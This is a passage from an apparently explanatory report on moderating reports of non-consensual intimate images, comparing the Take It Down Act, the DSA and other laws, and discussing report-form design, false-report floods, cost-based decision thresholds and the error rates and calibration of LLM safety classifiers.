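A day later, the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen "nudify" services, which use software to remove the clothes from pictures of people. It said that these companies appeared to have no process for requesting removal (FTC, 2026). It asked for a reply within 48 hours but made no formal finding that anyone had broken the law. Because the letters concerned the easiest kind of violation to prove, they also don't show how the FTC would treat a platform that reads a request, doubts it and wrongly denies it.

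The known court cases fall under the criminal part of the Act. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), which campaigned for the law, reports the first conviction. In April, James Strahler, who had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone, pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries. Federal authorities later seized two domains, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, for distributing sexual deepfakes. Orrick adds that federal prosecutors in New York announced two arrests.

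Neither Orrick's account in June nor ZwillGen's in July mentions an FTC case against a platform. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the agency was still inviting complaints on 23 September from people who had waited 48 hours without a response. The enforcement rate in the calculation above is therefore still a guess. For now platforms have to act on their own estimates, and a company that received a personal letter from the chairman will probably assume a higher rate than a small forum would.

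### The free-speech objection and the reply

Opponents argue that the removal duty is too broad because people can demand the removal of lawful images, and whoever posted them has no way to challenge the decision. The law's text supports them. To convict someone of publishing an image of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the image is not a matter of public concern and that the adult did not voluntarily expose what it shows in a public or commercial setting. The removal duty has neither condition. A woman who marched topless at a demonstration could ask a platform to remove a news photograph of her, and on a literal reading the platform would have to comply if she had not agreed to publication. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* likewise argues that the removal system may reach more material than the criminal ban.

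Some of the critics are victims' advocates. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American group that has campaigned for laws against NCII for over a decade, supported the criminal ban but warned that people could misuse the removal provision.

The bill had unusually broad support. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and more than 100 organisations, including Microsoft, endorsed it, according to NAAG's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*. Many state laws did not cover AI-made images. NCOSE wants companies to answer for their role in the abuse and regards the 48-hour duty as an important part of the law. The earlier interviews with victim-survivors, who complained most of late or missing answers, support its case. None of this resolves the concern about news photographs, but it explains why supporters refused to wait for a court to settle each dispute.

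Whether the federal Act is constitutional is still an open question. The highest courts of six states have upheld criminal bans on NCII, most of them under strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a speech restriction. But the Congressional Research Service identifies the removal duty as the main difference between the Act and those state laws, so the rulings are only a partial guide. A platform sued by the FTC might also argue that Section 230 protects it, because the Act doesn't address how the two laws interact.

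Much of the dispute is about what happens after the 48 hours. A counter-notice would do victims little harm if the image stayed hidden while the platform considered it, and it would give a wrongly accused poster a way to get the image restored. Platforms can already offer this voluntarily, because the Act protects them when they disable access to an image as well as when they remove it. But restoring the image would expose the platform to a penalty again, while leaving it down costs the platform almost nothing.

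### How the DSA attaches costs to both mistakes

The European Union's law puts less emphasis on fast removal and much more on procedure for both sides. It covers all illegal content, and several of its duties also apply to decisions under a platform's own rules.

Article 16 requires hosting services to let anyone report content they consider illegal. The notice should explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location, normally include the reporter's name and email address, and state that the reporter believes in good faith that the information is accurate and complete. The platform must make a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective decision, and tell the reporter the outcome, how to contest it, and whether it used automation. A notice gives the platform knowledge of illegal content only if a diligent company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.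 Once the platform has that knowledge, it must act quickly or risk liability for the content. A doubtful notice therefore puts less pressure on a platform to remove content than a formally complete notice may in the United States.

Article 17 requires the platform to give the poster a statement of reasons for any removal, demotion or account suspension, whether it considers the content illegal or against its own rules. The statement must include the facts, the law or rule the platform applied, any use of automation, and the ways to object.

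Article 20 then gives both parties at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform can't make them solely by automated means. An LLM could summarise Ruth's complaint and recommend an answer, but a system that closed it without human involvement, as Meta's did with the two appeals described earlier, would breach the article.

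Under Article 21, either party can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform must take part in good faith, but the body's decision doesn't bind it. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses doesn't have to cover the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith. Small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21.

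| | Take It Down Act | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | 48 hours | Timely, with no fixed number of hours |
| Who can report | The person shown or an authorised representative | Anyone |
| What the poster must receive | Nothing | A statement of reasons |
| Who can contest a decision | No appeal for either side; reporters can complain to the FTC | Reporter and poster, inside the platform and outside it |
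| Maximum penalty | $53,088 per violation | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

The 6% ceiling on fines applies to failures on either side, so a company risks a fine both for ignoring notices and for removing posts without giving reasons. An individual mistake costs much less, but the cost is again similar whichever party it hurts. Suppose one wronged user in 50 goes to a dispute body, and each case costs the platform $200. A false denial and a false approval then each cost $4 on average, and the break-even probability from these costs alone is 50%. Unlike the American Act, the DSA also gives posters some protection against false reports, because Article 23 requires platforms to suspend people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded notices.

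If a false denial of an NCII report does 11 times as much harm as a false approval, a law that penalises both equally gives the platform too little reason to favour the reporter. The DSA is better suited to defamation, where the two errors are closer to equal in harm.

### Deadlines in Britain and India

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, as passed, requires platforms to take illegal content down "swiftly" once they know about it, but sets no deadline in hours. It also requires them to handle complaints from both reporters and posters. In February 2026 the government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would require platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images (NCII) within 48 hours of a report, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue.

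India allows far less time. Since 20 February 2026, its rules have given platforms two hours, down from 24, to act on a complaint about nudity, sexual acts or impersonation, including altered images. A platform that misses the deadline can lose its legal protection for what users post.

If Ruth complained two hours after her photograph appeared, a platform that used all the time allowed would remove it at hour 4 under India's two-hour rule and at hour 50 under a 48-hour rule. On the rough curve from the previous section, the photograph would have had about 5,500 views by hour 4 and 8,400 by hour 50. But two hours is hardly enough time to find a reviewer who reads the right language, let alone to hear from the poster, so a platform with many complaints would have to leave most of these decisions to software.

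## Collecting reports that can be judged, and spotting false ones

A platform that must decide within two hours, or even 48, seldom has time to ask the reporter questions. It has to judge most cases on what the form collected, so a badly designed form can cause a false denial before any software analyzes the content. Suppose Ruth opens a menu that lists "nudity" and "harassment" but nothing about consent. If she picks "nudity", the platform learns only that somebody objects to a photograph of a woman in underwear, which its nudity rule may well allow. Under a rule like Meta's, the deciding fact is that Ruth is the woman in the photograph, but the form had no place for her to say so.

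Suppose 100 people file valid NCII reports, and the system upholds 80% of those filed in the right category but only 30% of those filed as ordinary nudity. If 30 people file theirs as ordinary nudity, the system upholds 56 + 9 = 65 reports, and the miss rate rises from 20% to 35%.

### What the forms collect

Harlan, Jo and Crockett went through the NCII reporting process on seven large platforms between February and May 2026 for *Mapping the Burden*, a Harvard white paper published that June. They recorded each screen, category and prompt in the order a victim would see them.

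| Platform | Where the menu puts NCII | An obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Top level, by name | Prefers logged-in reporters; accepts no screenshots as evidence |
| Google Search | Top level: "It shows a sexual image of me" | Urges people to sign in for faster help |
| Snapchat | Top level, as "leaked" nudes | Asks people to report twice, in the app and on the web |
| Facebook, Instagram | Inside bullying or nudity categories | Two routes, with no word on which gets the better review |
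| TikTok | Inside "Violence or abuse" or "Sexual content" | Hides the post from the reporter but not from others |
| X | Inside "Private or Non-Consensual Content" | Hides the post from the reporter but not from others |

Snapchat's wording fits a real photograph that was leaked, but not an AI-made nude with a woman's face added, because no real nude was leaked. The news site Indicator, which checked 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the Take It Down deadline, found no option for deepfakes in Snapchat's app either. It found some way to report everywhere except at Apple, but Bluesky appeared to accept reports only from people with an account. Requiring an account shuts out anyone who left the platform to get away from an abuser.

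Most in-app menus also allow only one category, although NCII often comes with a home address, a fake profile or a threat. X, Snapchat and Google provide a free-text box in at least some of their forms, where reporters can describe the rest. But Harlan and colleagues point out that reporters need to know whether a person or a machine will read what they write before they decide whether to describe the abuse again.

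None of the seven platforms gave reporters a clear timeline or a channel for follow-up questions. Harlan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, in which more than half of the people who reported NCII got no response and 41% reported content more than three times to get one. Without a case number, each attempt becomes a new report, and the details that would prove the case are scattered across several files. European auditors have found a similar failing. According to the accounting firm KPMG, 43% of the DSA audit reports for 2024/25 contained a negative opinion on compliance with the duty to tell reporters about the decision and how to contest it.

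The white paper maps reporting forms but doesn't measure outcomes, so it can't show how many valid reports fail because of the forms. Most of its recommendations are easy enough to adopt anyway. Harlan and colleagues recommend a clearly labelled form that works without an account and opens automatically when an app user picks NCII. They also recommend letting people choose several categories. These changes don't harm posters, because they only give whoever judges the report more information.

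Their proposal to "remove first, verify later" is more contentious. The platform would take an image down on the reporter's word that it shows her without her consent, and restore it later if a check or an appeal showed otherwise. According to the white paper, Reddit received 137,536 NCII reports in the first half of 2025 and acted on 49.7% of them. Under the proposal, it would also have hidden the images in the other 69,000 or so reports. Those reports include duplicates, false reports and genuine reports wrongly rejected. Outsiders can't tell how many there are of each, so it isn't clear whether the proposal would mainly have helped victims or hidden lawful pictures. Harlan and colleagues rely on a strong appeal process to limit the damage, and they acknowledge that the Take It Down Act doesn't require one.

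### Letting an LLM help the reporter

Picking a category is even harder when the categories are laws. Facebook's form for illegal content in Germany lists more than 20 legal provisions. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested whether an LLM could help people fill in a form like this.

The researchers recruited 489 people in Germany, kept 450 after exclusions, and showed each person a mock feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal. Participants had to report the illegal posts, choose the provision each one broke, explain why, and recommend an action. A third of them worked without help. Another third had an assistant that highlighted one provision and briefly explained why. The last third had an assistant that gave arguments for and against several provisions and left the choice open. For each person with an assistant, the researchers made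 the advice right on one illegal post and wrong on the other. The wrong advice pointed to a closely related provision, an overly broad one or an irrelevant one. The assistant that covered several provisions gave the stronger arguments for the same wrong provision.

| | One suggestion | Balanced arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
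| Median time when the AI was right | 3 min 24 s | 3 min 56 s |

The small gap in the first row could be due to chance, but the 28-point gap in the second is far too large to be. If both measured gaps are accurate, the single suggestion works better overall only when the assistant is right more than about 86% of the time. Balanced arguments helped most when the wrong provision was closely related to the right one, and least when it was irrelevant, since people could often spot an irrelevant suggestion on their own.

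Neither assistant improved the explanations. Two trained coders rated them for completeness and depth of reasoning, among other things, and found no reliable difference between the three groups. The explanations matter because a DSA notice has to say why the content is illegal, and the person who judges it needs that reasoning more than a ticked box. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest that an assistant should point out what is missing from a draft instead of arguing the case. It could prompt Ruth to say whether she is the person shown and whether she agreed to publication.

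The accuracy tests compared the two assistants with each other, so they don't show that either one is more accurate than an ordinary form. The experiment also can't show whether assistants lead to more false reports, because the researchers excluded people who had reported harmless posts. An assistant that makes reporting easier will also make it easier for people who are lying. The participants were paid volunteers classifying strangers' posts, and someone who has just found her own picture online may accept the first suggestion more readily than they did.

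### Why reports are not votes

Some reports are mistaken without being dishonest, because people are quicker to object to attacks on their own side. Enock, Margetts and Bright measured this in five experiments with Americans (*Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*, 2026). In the first four, about 320 participants each read 24 abusive and 24 mildly critical comments and flagged any they would normally report. Everyone in an experiment read the same comments, but half of the participants saw them aimed at their own group and half at the opposing one.

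| Topic | Abuse of own side flagged | Abuse of other side flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Political party | 50.5% | 43.8% |
| Vaccination | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Climate change | 56.5% | 48.6% |
| Abortion | 65.4% | 53.7% |

The paper's summary gives the bias as 17% to 63%, but those figures match increases in the odds of flagging, not the probability. In the abortion experiment, the odds were 63% higher for abuse aimed at one's own side than for abuse aimed at the other, while the share flagged was only 22% higher. In the other three experiments, the share was 12% to 16% higher. The bias also differed by party. Republicans flagged 54.9% of the abuse aimed at Republicans and 41.8% of the abuse aimed at Democrats, while Democrats flagged about 46% of each.

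A single flag is still good evidence. In the climate experiment, participants flagged 52.5% of the abuse and only 2.5% of the criticism, so a flag was 21 times as likely on an abusive comment as on a critical one. If one comment in 100 is abusive and a randomly chosen viewer flags one, the chance that it is abusive rises from 1% to about 18%. If a second viewer, chosen independently, flags it too, the chance rises to 82%. But flags from people following the first person's instructions add nothing, however many there are.

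A rule that removes a post after a certain number of reports doesn't account for this or for how many people saw the post. People in the climate experiment flagged 4.6% of the mild criticism of their own side and 0.5% of the mild criticism of the other side. At those rates, a mild criticism would get 46 flags if 1,000 people on the side it criticizes read it, but only five if 1,000 people on the other side did. An abusive comment that only 50 people read would get about 26. A rule that removes posts at 30 flags would take down the criticism where its targets read it and leave the abuse up. Real numbers would be lower, since the experiment asked people to look for offensive comments. Enock and colleagues cite a British survey in which only 20% of internet users had reported the last harmful thing they saw.

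Counting suits NCII worst of all, because Ruth's one report is worth more than any number from strangers.

### Reports filed in bad faith

Organised groups exploit rules that act on the number of reports. In Are's interviews, creators blamed malicious reports for the loss of their accounts, but reliable figures on how often such attacks happen are hard to find.

False reports are better measured in copyright. Platforms tend to act on copyright notices, and in a test on X they were far more effective than NCII reports. This also makes them attractive to people with no claim at all. Google's *Transparency Report* separates invalid YouTube removal requests from those that its reviewers consider abusive, such as a creator's attempt to remove a competitor's video. In the first half of 2021, 8.6% of the requests sent through YouTube's public web form were abusive and another 6.5% were invalid,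 according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*. Under Content ID, the matching system that YouTube reserves for vetted rights holders, abusive and invalid claims together came to less than 1%. By YouTube's count, abuse still made up more than 6% of web form requests in 2025. These figures include only the false claims that reviewers noticed, because a convincing one would have counted as a valid removal.

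Software now produces more notices than people can read. Google Search processed more than five billion copyright removal requests in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*, and many of the addresses had never been in its index. Microsoft received requests to remove about 255 million addresses from Bing in the first half of 2026, or 1.4 million a day, and accepted 99.71% of them. That figure excludes requests that failed a preliminary check, and acceptance doesn't prove that a claim was true.

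Staff at Automattic, which owns WordPress.com, processed 838 unusable reports from one company, Enforcity, in the second half of 2025, according to Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026). Enforcity had sent AI-generated copyright notices about material that Automattic didn't host, and it kept sending them after repeated corrections. Automattic suspects that firms like this earn money for each report they submit, whether or not it is legitimate.

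Defamation claims are harder to check, and platforms treat them very differently. Automattic says it routinely pushes back against demands that would suppress opinion. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) records 930,825 defamation notices about Google Maps, where customers review businesses, in the first half of 2025. Google took 919,363 actions against Maps content it deemed illegal, and it processed about two-thirds of all Maps notices without human involvement. One notice can lead to several actions, so the exact approval rate is unknown, but it must be hard to keep an honest negative review up after a complaint. We earlier put the cost ratio for defamation near 1, which doesn't justify such one-sided results unless nearly all the notices are valid.

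No comparable figures exist for false NCII reports. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that she expects people to use the Take It Down Act against trans people, sex workers whose images are consensual, and political speech. Harlan and colleagues, who want faster removal, also ask platforms to publish the share of reported images that turn out not to be NCII. Until platforms do, the rate of misuse could be high or negligible.

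### What a flood does to precision

Suppose a platform normally gets 1,000 reports a week, of which 300 are valid, so prevalence is 30%. Then an organised campaign adds 5,000 false ones, and prevalence falls to 5%. The software still has a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| | Normal week | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports | 300 | 300 |
| Invalid reports | 700 | 5,700 |
| Correct removals | 240 | 240 |
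| False approvals | 70 | 570 |
| Precision | 77% | 30% |

In a normal week about 77% of removals are right, but during the flood fewer than one in three are. To get back to 77%, the platform would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to 1.2%. If it does this by demanding more evidence from everyone, it will also deny many of the 300 valid reports, so the campaign will have hurt reporters as well as posters.

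The fixed 10% is the weakest assumption here. Enforcity's notices pointed to pages that didn't exist, so nobody could uphold them, and a flood of such notices would leave precision at 77%. If the campaign instead used an LLM to write 5,000 plausible complaints and 30% of them succeeded, precision would fall to 13%.

Even a flood of obvious nonsense uses up reviewers' time. If staff can read 1,000 reports a week and pick them at random, they will reach only 50 of the 300 valid ones. On a platform that closes unread reports after 48 hours, most of the other 250 become false denials.

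### What each defence costs a first-time victim

Grouping reports by the content they concern harms victims the least. If the 5,000 false reports target five posts, the platform has five extra cases to judge, and prevalence stays close to 30%. But when the platform merges reports, it has to keep each reporter's statement. Otherwise a report from the woman in a picture could get lost among complaints about nudity.

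A signed statement also takes little effort. Ruth only has to confirm that she is the person shown and that she did not agree to publication, which the platform needs to know anyway. The statement deters liars only if they expect consequences, and even though American copyright law makes them liable for damages, at least 6% of requests through YouTube's web form in 2025 were abusive. Heavy legal wording can also frighten honest people, particularly those who, like the girl banned from Discord, have already been punished for reporting. A plain sentence that covers only what the reporter knows is less likely to frighten them.

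Identity checks deter more liars, but they require a victim to give her identity documents to the company hosting the abuse. They are hardest on teenagers and on people who have fled without their papers. They prove who is filing, but not that she is the person in the picture or that she didn't consent. Suppose a check during the flood drives away 90% of the false reporters and 30% of the genuine ones. Precision recovers to 75%, but correct removals fall from 240 to 168. The platform would still record a miss rate of 20%, because the people who gave up at the identity check never filed a report.

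Track records work well for organisations. Point de Contact, a French group with "trusted flagger" status under the DSA, sent platforms 29,640 notifications in 2025, and 97% led to removal. YouTube likewise reserves its stronger copyright tools for people with a history of valid requests or a demonstrated need, though anyone can use its web form. This caution makes sense for Content ID because, as TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* explains, one bad reference file can produce thousands of false claims.

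A first-time victim has no reporting record. If the system gives her the average score of unknown reporters, a flood of false reports lowers that average to almost nothing just when she needs help. The platform can avoid this by using a good record to speed up a report but not counting a missing record against it. A victim can also report through a trusted organisation that has a good record, but few people seem to do this. Of the 741,820 notices that Google received about YouTube in the first half of 2025, trusted flaggers sent 22.

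The DSA requires platforms to suspend people who frequently send manifestly unfounded notices, which places no initial burden on first-time reporters. Platforms hardly ever do it. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis of the largest platforms' own DSA reports, counts 438 such suspensions in the second half of 2025, against 1,654,304 for manifestly unfounded complaints, which are appeals against platforms' decisions, not reports of harmful content. YouTube accounts for 1,516,915 of the suspensions for complaints, so the contrast mostly reflects how one company treats people who appeal. There may be only 438 suspensions for notices because persistent false reporters are rare, because platforms discard their reports without suspending them, or because many have no account to suspend.

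A stricter policy could easily penalize victims, because they report often. Suppose Ruth's photograph spreads and she files ten valid reports, each with a 20% chance of being wrongly denied. If the platform suspends anyone after three rejected reports, and the errors are independent, she has a 32% chance of losing her right to report. A platform can prevent this by counting only reports that a reviewer has found to be deliberately false, and by adding repeat reports about the same picture to the original case.

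## Choosing a model and setting the threshold for action

Even a well-designed form leaves some reports in doubt. If the software estimates a 30% chance that Ruth's report is valid, the platform still has to remove the photograph or leave it up. It can decide using a short formula that converts the cost ratio into a threshold.

### From a cost ratio to a threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a report is valid, and let *R* be the cost ratio, which a platform can estimate with the scoring exercise described earlier. A false approval counts as one unit of harm, a false denial as *R* units and a correct decision as zero.

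Denying the report does harm only if the report is valid, so the expected cost of denial is *p* × *R*. Upholding it does harm only if it is invalid, so the expected cost of upholding is 1 − *p*. Upholding is therefore cheaper when

1 − *p* < *pR*.

Adding *p* to both sides gives 1 < *p*(1 + *R*), so the platform should uphold the report when

*p* > 1 / (1 + *R*).

A ratio of 9 gives a threshold of 0.10. For a report with a 15% chance of being valid, the expected loss is then 1.35 units from denying it and 0.85 from upholding it, so the platform should uphold it even though it is probably invalid.

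| Cost ratio | Uphold above | Where the ratio might apply |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 8.3% | Removing an intimate image (invented scores from earlier) |
| 9 | 10% | |
| 1.5 | 40% | Removing the image and banning the account (same scores) |
| 1 | 50% | Both mistakes equally bad |
| 1/9 | 90% | |

Ruth's report, at 30%, justifies removing the photograph but not closing her former boyfriend's account.

The formula is standard in decision theory. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, showed how to apply such costs to machine classifiers. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses the same rule to decide which donated kidneys should leave the normal waiting-list sequence. The earlier break-even formula for legal penalties is the same rule, with dollars in place of harm.

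### What an existing threshold implies

Solving the formula for *R* gives the cost ratio behind any threshold *t*:

*R* = (1 − *t*) / *t*.

A platform that upholds reports only when the estimated probability of abuse is above 0.90 acts as if wrongly leaving one reporter exposed were 0.10/0.90, or one-ninth, as bad as wrongly removing one post.

Meta has used an even higher threshold for fraud. Horwitz (2025), who reviewed internal company documents for Reuters, found that Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. That threshold implies that a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as failing to ban a fraudster. Meta charged suspected fraudsters below the threshold higher advertising rates, so this ratio strictly compares a ban with a surcharge, not with doing nothing. Other documents indicate that the implied ratio depended on the customer. Meta blocked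 a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. A Meta spokesman said the documents gave a selective view that distorted the company's approach.

The cost ratio doesn't predict how many mistakes of each kind will occur. Suppose 50 reports score 0.02, 50 score 0.98, and the scores are accurate. The platform can then expect one false denial and one false approval whether it sets the threshold at 0.10 or at 0.90, because no report scores between the two. People also confuse the costs of mistakes with their numbers when they interpret the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. *Burden of Proof*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, imagines doctors following a similar slogan about treating the sick and the healthy, and calls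 it "confused, indeed absurd". A sensible doctor considers how likely the disease is and how much the treatment would help a sick patient or hurt a healthy one, rather than aiming for a set ratio of mistakes.

### The objection to putting numbers on harm

Many people will object that nobody can weigh a woman's lasting exposure against a stranger's lost account. The harms differ in kind and fall on different people, and a ratio of 11 makes a moral judgment look like a measurement.

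The inverse formula addresses part of this. A platform has to do something with a report that is 30% likely to be valid. If it treats similar reports alike and is more willing to uphold those more likely to be valid, it starts upholding them at some probability, and that probability implies a ratio. If the platform doesn't write the ratio down, reporters and posters have a harder time challenging it, and two reviewers can apply very different ratios to identical cases without anyone noticing.

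But the formula can't show that the ratio is right, or even that anyone at the company thinks it is. An engineer may have picked 0.90 because it seemed cautious.

It also assumes that harms to different people can be added together. At a ratio of 11, one woman's exposure counts the same as 11 people each losing a holiday picture. Someone who thinks no number of lost pictures could outweigh her exposure can accept the reasoning about thresholds so far and still reject adding these harms together. A very high ratio partly reflects this view, and a limit on the share of victims denied reflects it better, as explained below. No value of *R* addresses complaints unrelated to thresholds, such as that of the victim-survivors interviewed earlier, who wanted somebody to read and answer what they had written.

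The probability is open to a similar objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives the example of a murder trial with a DNA match, an eyewitness, earlier threats and an alibi from a friend, and raises the question of how to combine them. No court has records of past trials with exactly that mix of evidence. A large platform handles thousands of similar reports, so it can check whether about 30% of those it scored at 0.30 turned out to be valid. For rare kinds of reports, the platform lacks enough similar cases to do this, much like the court, so its probabilities deserve less trust.

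### How thirteen models err

The formula also depends on the model that supplies *p*. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested 13 models by having each decide whether to flag the same items. The items came from seven public test sets, which include harmful requests to chatbots, hostile statements about social groups, descriptions of immoral acts, and harmless questions that sound dangerous. Each set supplied about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful.

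Six of the models were general-purpose LLMs with public weights, and four were guards, which developers train specifically to screen content. Hu added three more for reference. In the table, harmful items stand in for valid reports and benign items for invalid ones.

| Model | Type | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 7.7% | 84.8% |
| Mistral-7B | General | 10.2% | 40.3% |
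| Gemma-2-9B | General | 7.5% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General | 8.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 26.1% | 15.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | General | 54.1% | 9.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reference | 20.8% | 16.5% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | Reference | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | Reference | 24.9% | 5.7% |
| Aegis 7B | Guard | 16.7% | 18.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | Guard | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard | 34.5% | 4.8% |
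| ShieldGemma 9B | Guard | 50.2% | 3.8% |

Llama flagged 85% of the benign items, including someone's account of how hard and freeing it was to come out to their parents. OLMo missed 54% of the harmful items, including the statement that "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur. If a platform used these models to judge reports, Llama's errors would mostly hurt posters, while OLMo's would mostly hurt the people reporting abuse.

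All four guards raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but two of them missed a third or more of the harmful items. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so it let through most of the harms in one of the broader test sets. The comparison between the guards and the general-purpose models is slightly uneven because Hu left the set on immoral acts out of the guards' results, and WildGuard and Aegis were each trained on data that overlapped with one of the test sets.

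Whether a model leans toward misses or false alarms can also depend on trivial details of the prompt. Hu asked the models to answer (A) to flag an item and (B) to leave it alone, then swapped the letters for four models on three of the sets. The swap reversed the balance between misses and false alarms in four of the 12 combinations of model and set. On the immoral acts, Gemma's miss rate rose from 6% to 46%, and OLMo's false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. Rewording the instructions reversed the balance in only one combination. A platform therefore has to measure error rates with the exact prompt it will use.

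### Choosing between two models

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 reports, 20% of them valid, and can use either Gemma-2-9B or gpt-4.1-mini. If the error rates in the table held for these reports, Gemma would wrongly deny 7.5% of the 2,000 valid reports and wrongly uphold 27.2% of the 8,000 invalid ones.

| | Gemma-2-9B | gpt-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| False denials | 150 | 498 |
| False approvals | 2,176 | 456 |
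| Precision | 46% | 77% |
| Total cost at a ratio of 1.5 | 2,401 | 1,203 |
| Total cost at a ratio of 4.9 | 2,911 | 2,896 |
| Total cost at a ratio of 11 | 3,826 | 5,934 |

Switching from gpt-4.1-mini to Gemma prevents 348 false denials and adds 1,720 false approvals. The switch is worthwhile if a false denial is at least about 4.9 times (1,720/348) as bad as a false approval. With the invented scores from earlier, the platform should use Gemma to decide whether to remove an intimate image and gpt-4.1-mini to decide whether to ban the account as well. At a ratio of 11, Gemma would still be the better of the two, even though more than half of its removals would be wrong.

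The people who set the ratio only have to agree here on whether it is above or below 4.9. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* reports its results at seven ratios from 0.1 to 9, and a platform whose advisers disagree could do the same.

The crossover also depends on prevalence. If 60% of the reports were valid, Gemma would have the lower error cost at any ratio above 0.8. If an organised campaign pushed prevalence down to 5%, the ratio would have to exceed 23. Hu reaches the same conclusion with an error-cost formula that combines prevalence with the two error rates. OLMo misses more than half of the harmful items, but it has the lowest error cost of the general-purpose models when harmful content is rare and a miss isn't much worse than a false alarm.

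Qwen2.5-32B would make 174 false denials and 1,488 false approvals, which gives it a lower weighted error total than either of the other two models at any ratio between about 3.2 and 29. However, Hu ran it only once and treats its results as indicative. Above a ratio of about 39, upholding every report unread would give a lower total than using any of the three models, so a platform with such a ratio needs better evidence or a better model.

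These figures illustrate how to choose a model, but a platform shouldn't base its choice on them. Safety-Flag's items are short English texts without the photographs, account history or reporter's statement that a real report can include, and the models judged whether the text was harmful, not whether a complaint about it was valid. Error rates also varied widely between test sets. OLMo missed 94% of the harmful items in one set and 16% in another. Most of the models are small and date from around 2024, so they are far behind the best models of late 2026, though a platform with millions of reports may still use small ones to save money. Before choosing, a platform should test each candidate on a few thousand of its own past reports, after people with better information have judged them again.

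### Correcting an overconfident score

So far each model has only given a yes or a no. If a platform can see the underlying scores, it can also move the threshold, so it should compare the models at the best threshold for each. But the formula works only if the scores are calibrated, so that a score of 0.10 means a 10% chance of validity.

All six general-purpose models in Safety-Flag were overconfident. Hu grouped each model's answers by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. The average gap was 17 percentage points for Gemma and 37 for Llama.

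Overconfidence is especially harmful when the threshold is far from 0.5. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a medical screening example in which a cost ratio of 2 lowers the threshold from one-half to one-third. A patient whose true risk is 40% should then get a positive result. But an overconfident model overstates the chance that the patient is healthy and puts the risk at 23%, so the patient gets a negative result, as they would have under the original threshold.

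Temperature scaling can correct this. It takes three steps:

1. Convert the score *s* into log-odds, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which are zero at 0.5, positive above it and negative below it.
2. Divide the log-odds by a number *T*, the temperature.
3. Convert the result back into a probability.

A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. In the medical example, the overconfident model's log-odds are three times too large, so a temperature of 3 turns 23% back into 40%. An engineer finds *T* by trying values on labelled examples and keeping the one that makes the true labels most probable.

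For each model, Hu fitted one temperature on half of the items and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 20 random splits. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama and reduced the average calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Gemma's gap fell from 17 points to 4. Its temperature of 6.2 changes a score of 0.99 to 0.68 and a score of 0.01 to 0.32.

Scaling never moves a score across 0.5 or changes the order of the scores. Hu therefore reports that it leaves every verdict the same, which is true for a system that flags everything above 0.5. But it matters a great deal at a threshold of 0.10, where a report that Gemma scores at 0.01 would be flagged only after scaling.

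Good average calibration can hide serious errors. Before scaling, OLMo had nearly the smallest average gap of the six models, at 13 points, but its gap was 31 points on harmful items and 6 on benign ones. A platform should check calibration separately for each type of report, and for valid and invalid reports within each type.

When a company hides the probabilities behind its model's answers, as OpenAI does for gpt-5.4-mini, a platform can instead ask the model to state its confidence from 1 to 10. In Hu's tests, these stated figures were better calibrated than the underlying probabilities for all six general-purpose models, but they ranked the errors less well. A ten-point scale is also too coarse for a threshold of 8.3%.

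### Correcting a score when prevalence changes

Scores that are calibrated on the training data can still be wrong in use if the mix of reports is different. Engineers often train on balanced data, half valid and half invalid. A score of 0.5 from such a model means that the evidence points neither way. If only 10% of incoming reports are valid, a report with that score has a 10% chance of being valid, so its score should be 0.10.

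The general correction uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. If *b* is the share of valid reports in the training data and *π* is the share among current reports, then

corrected odds = original odds × [*π*/(1 − *π*)] ÷ [*b*/(1 − *b*)].

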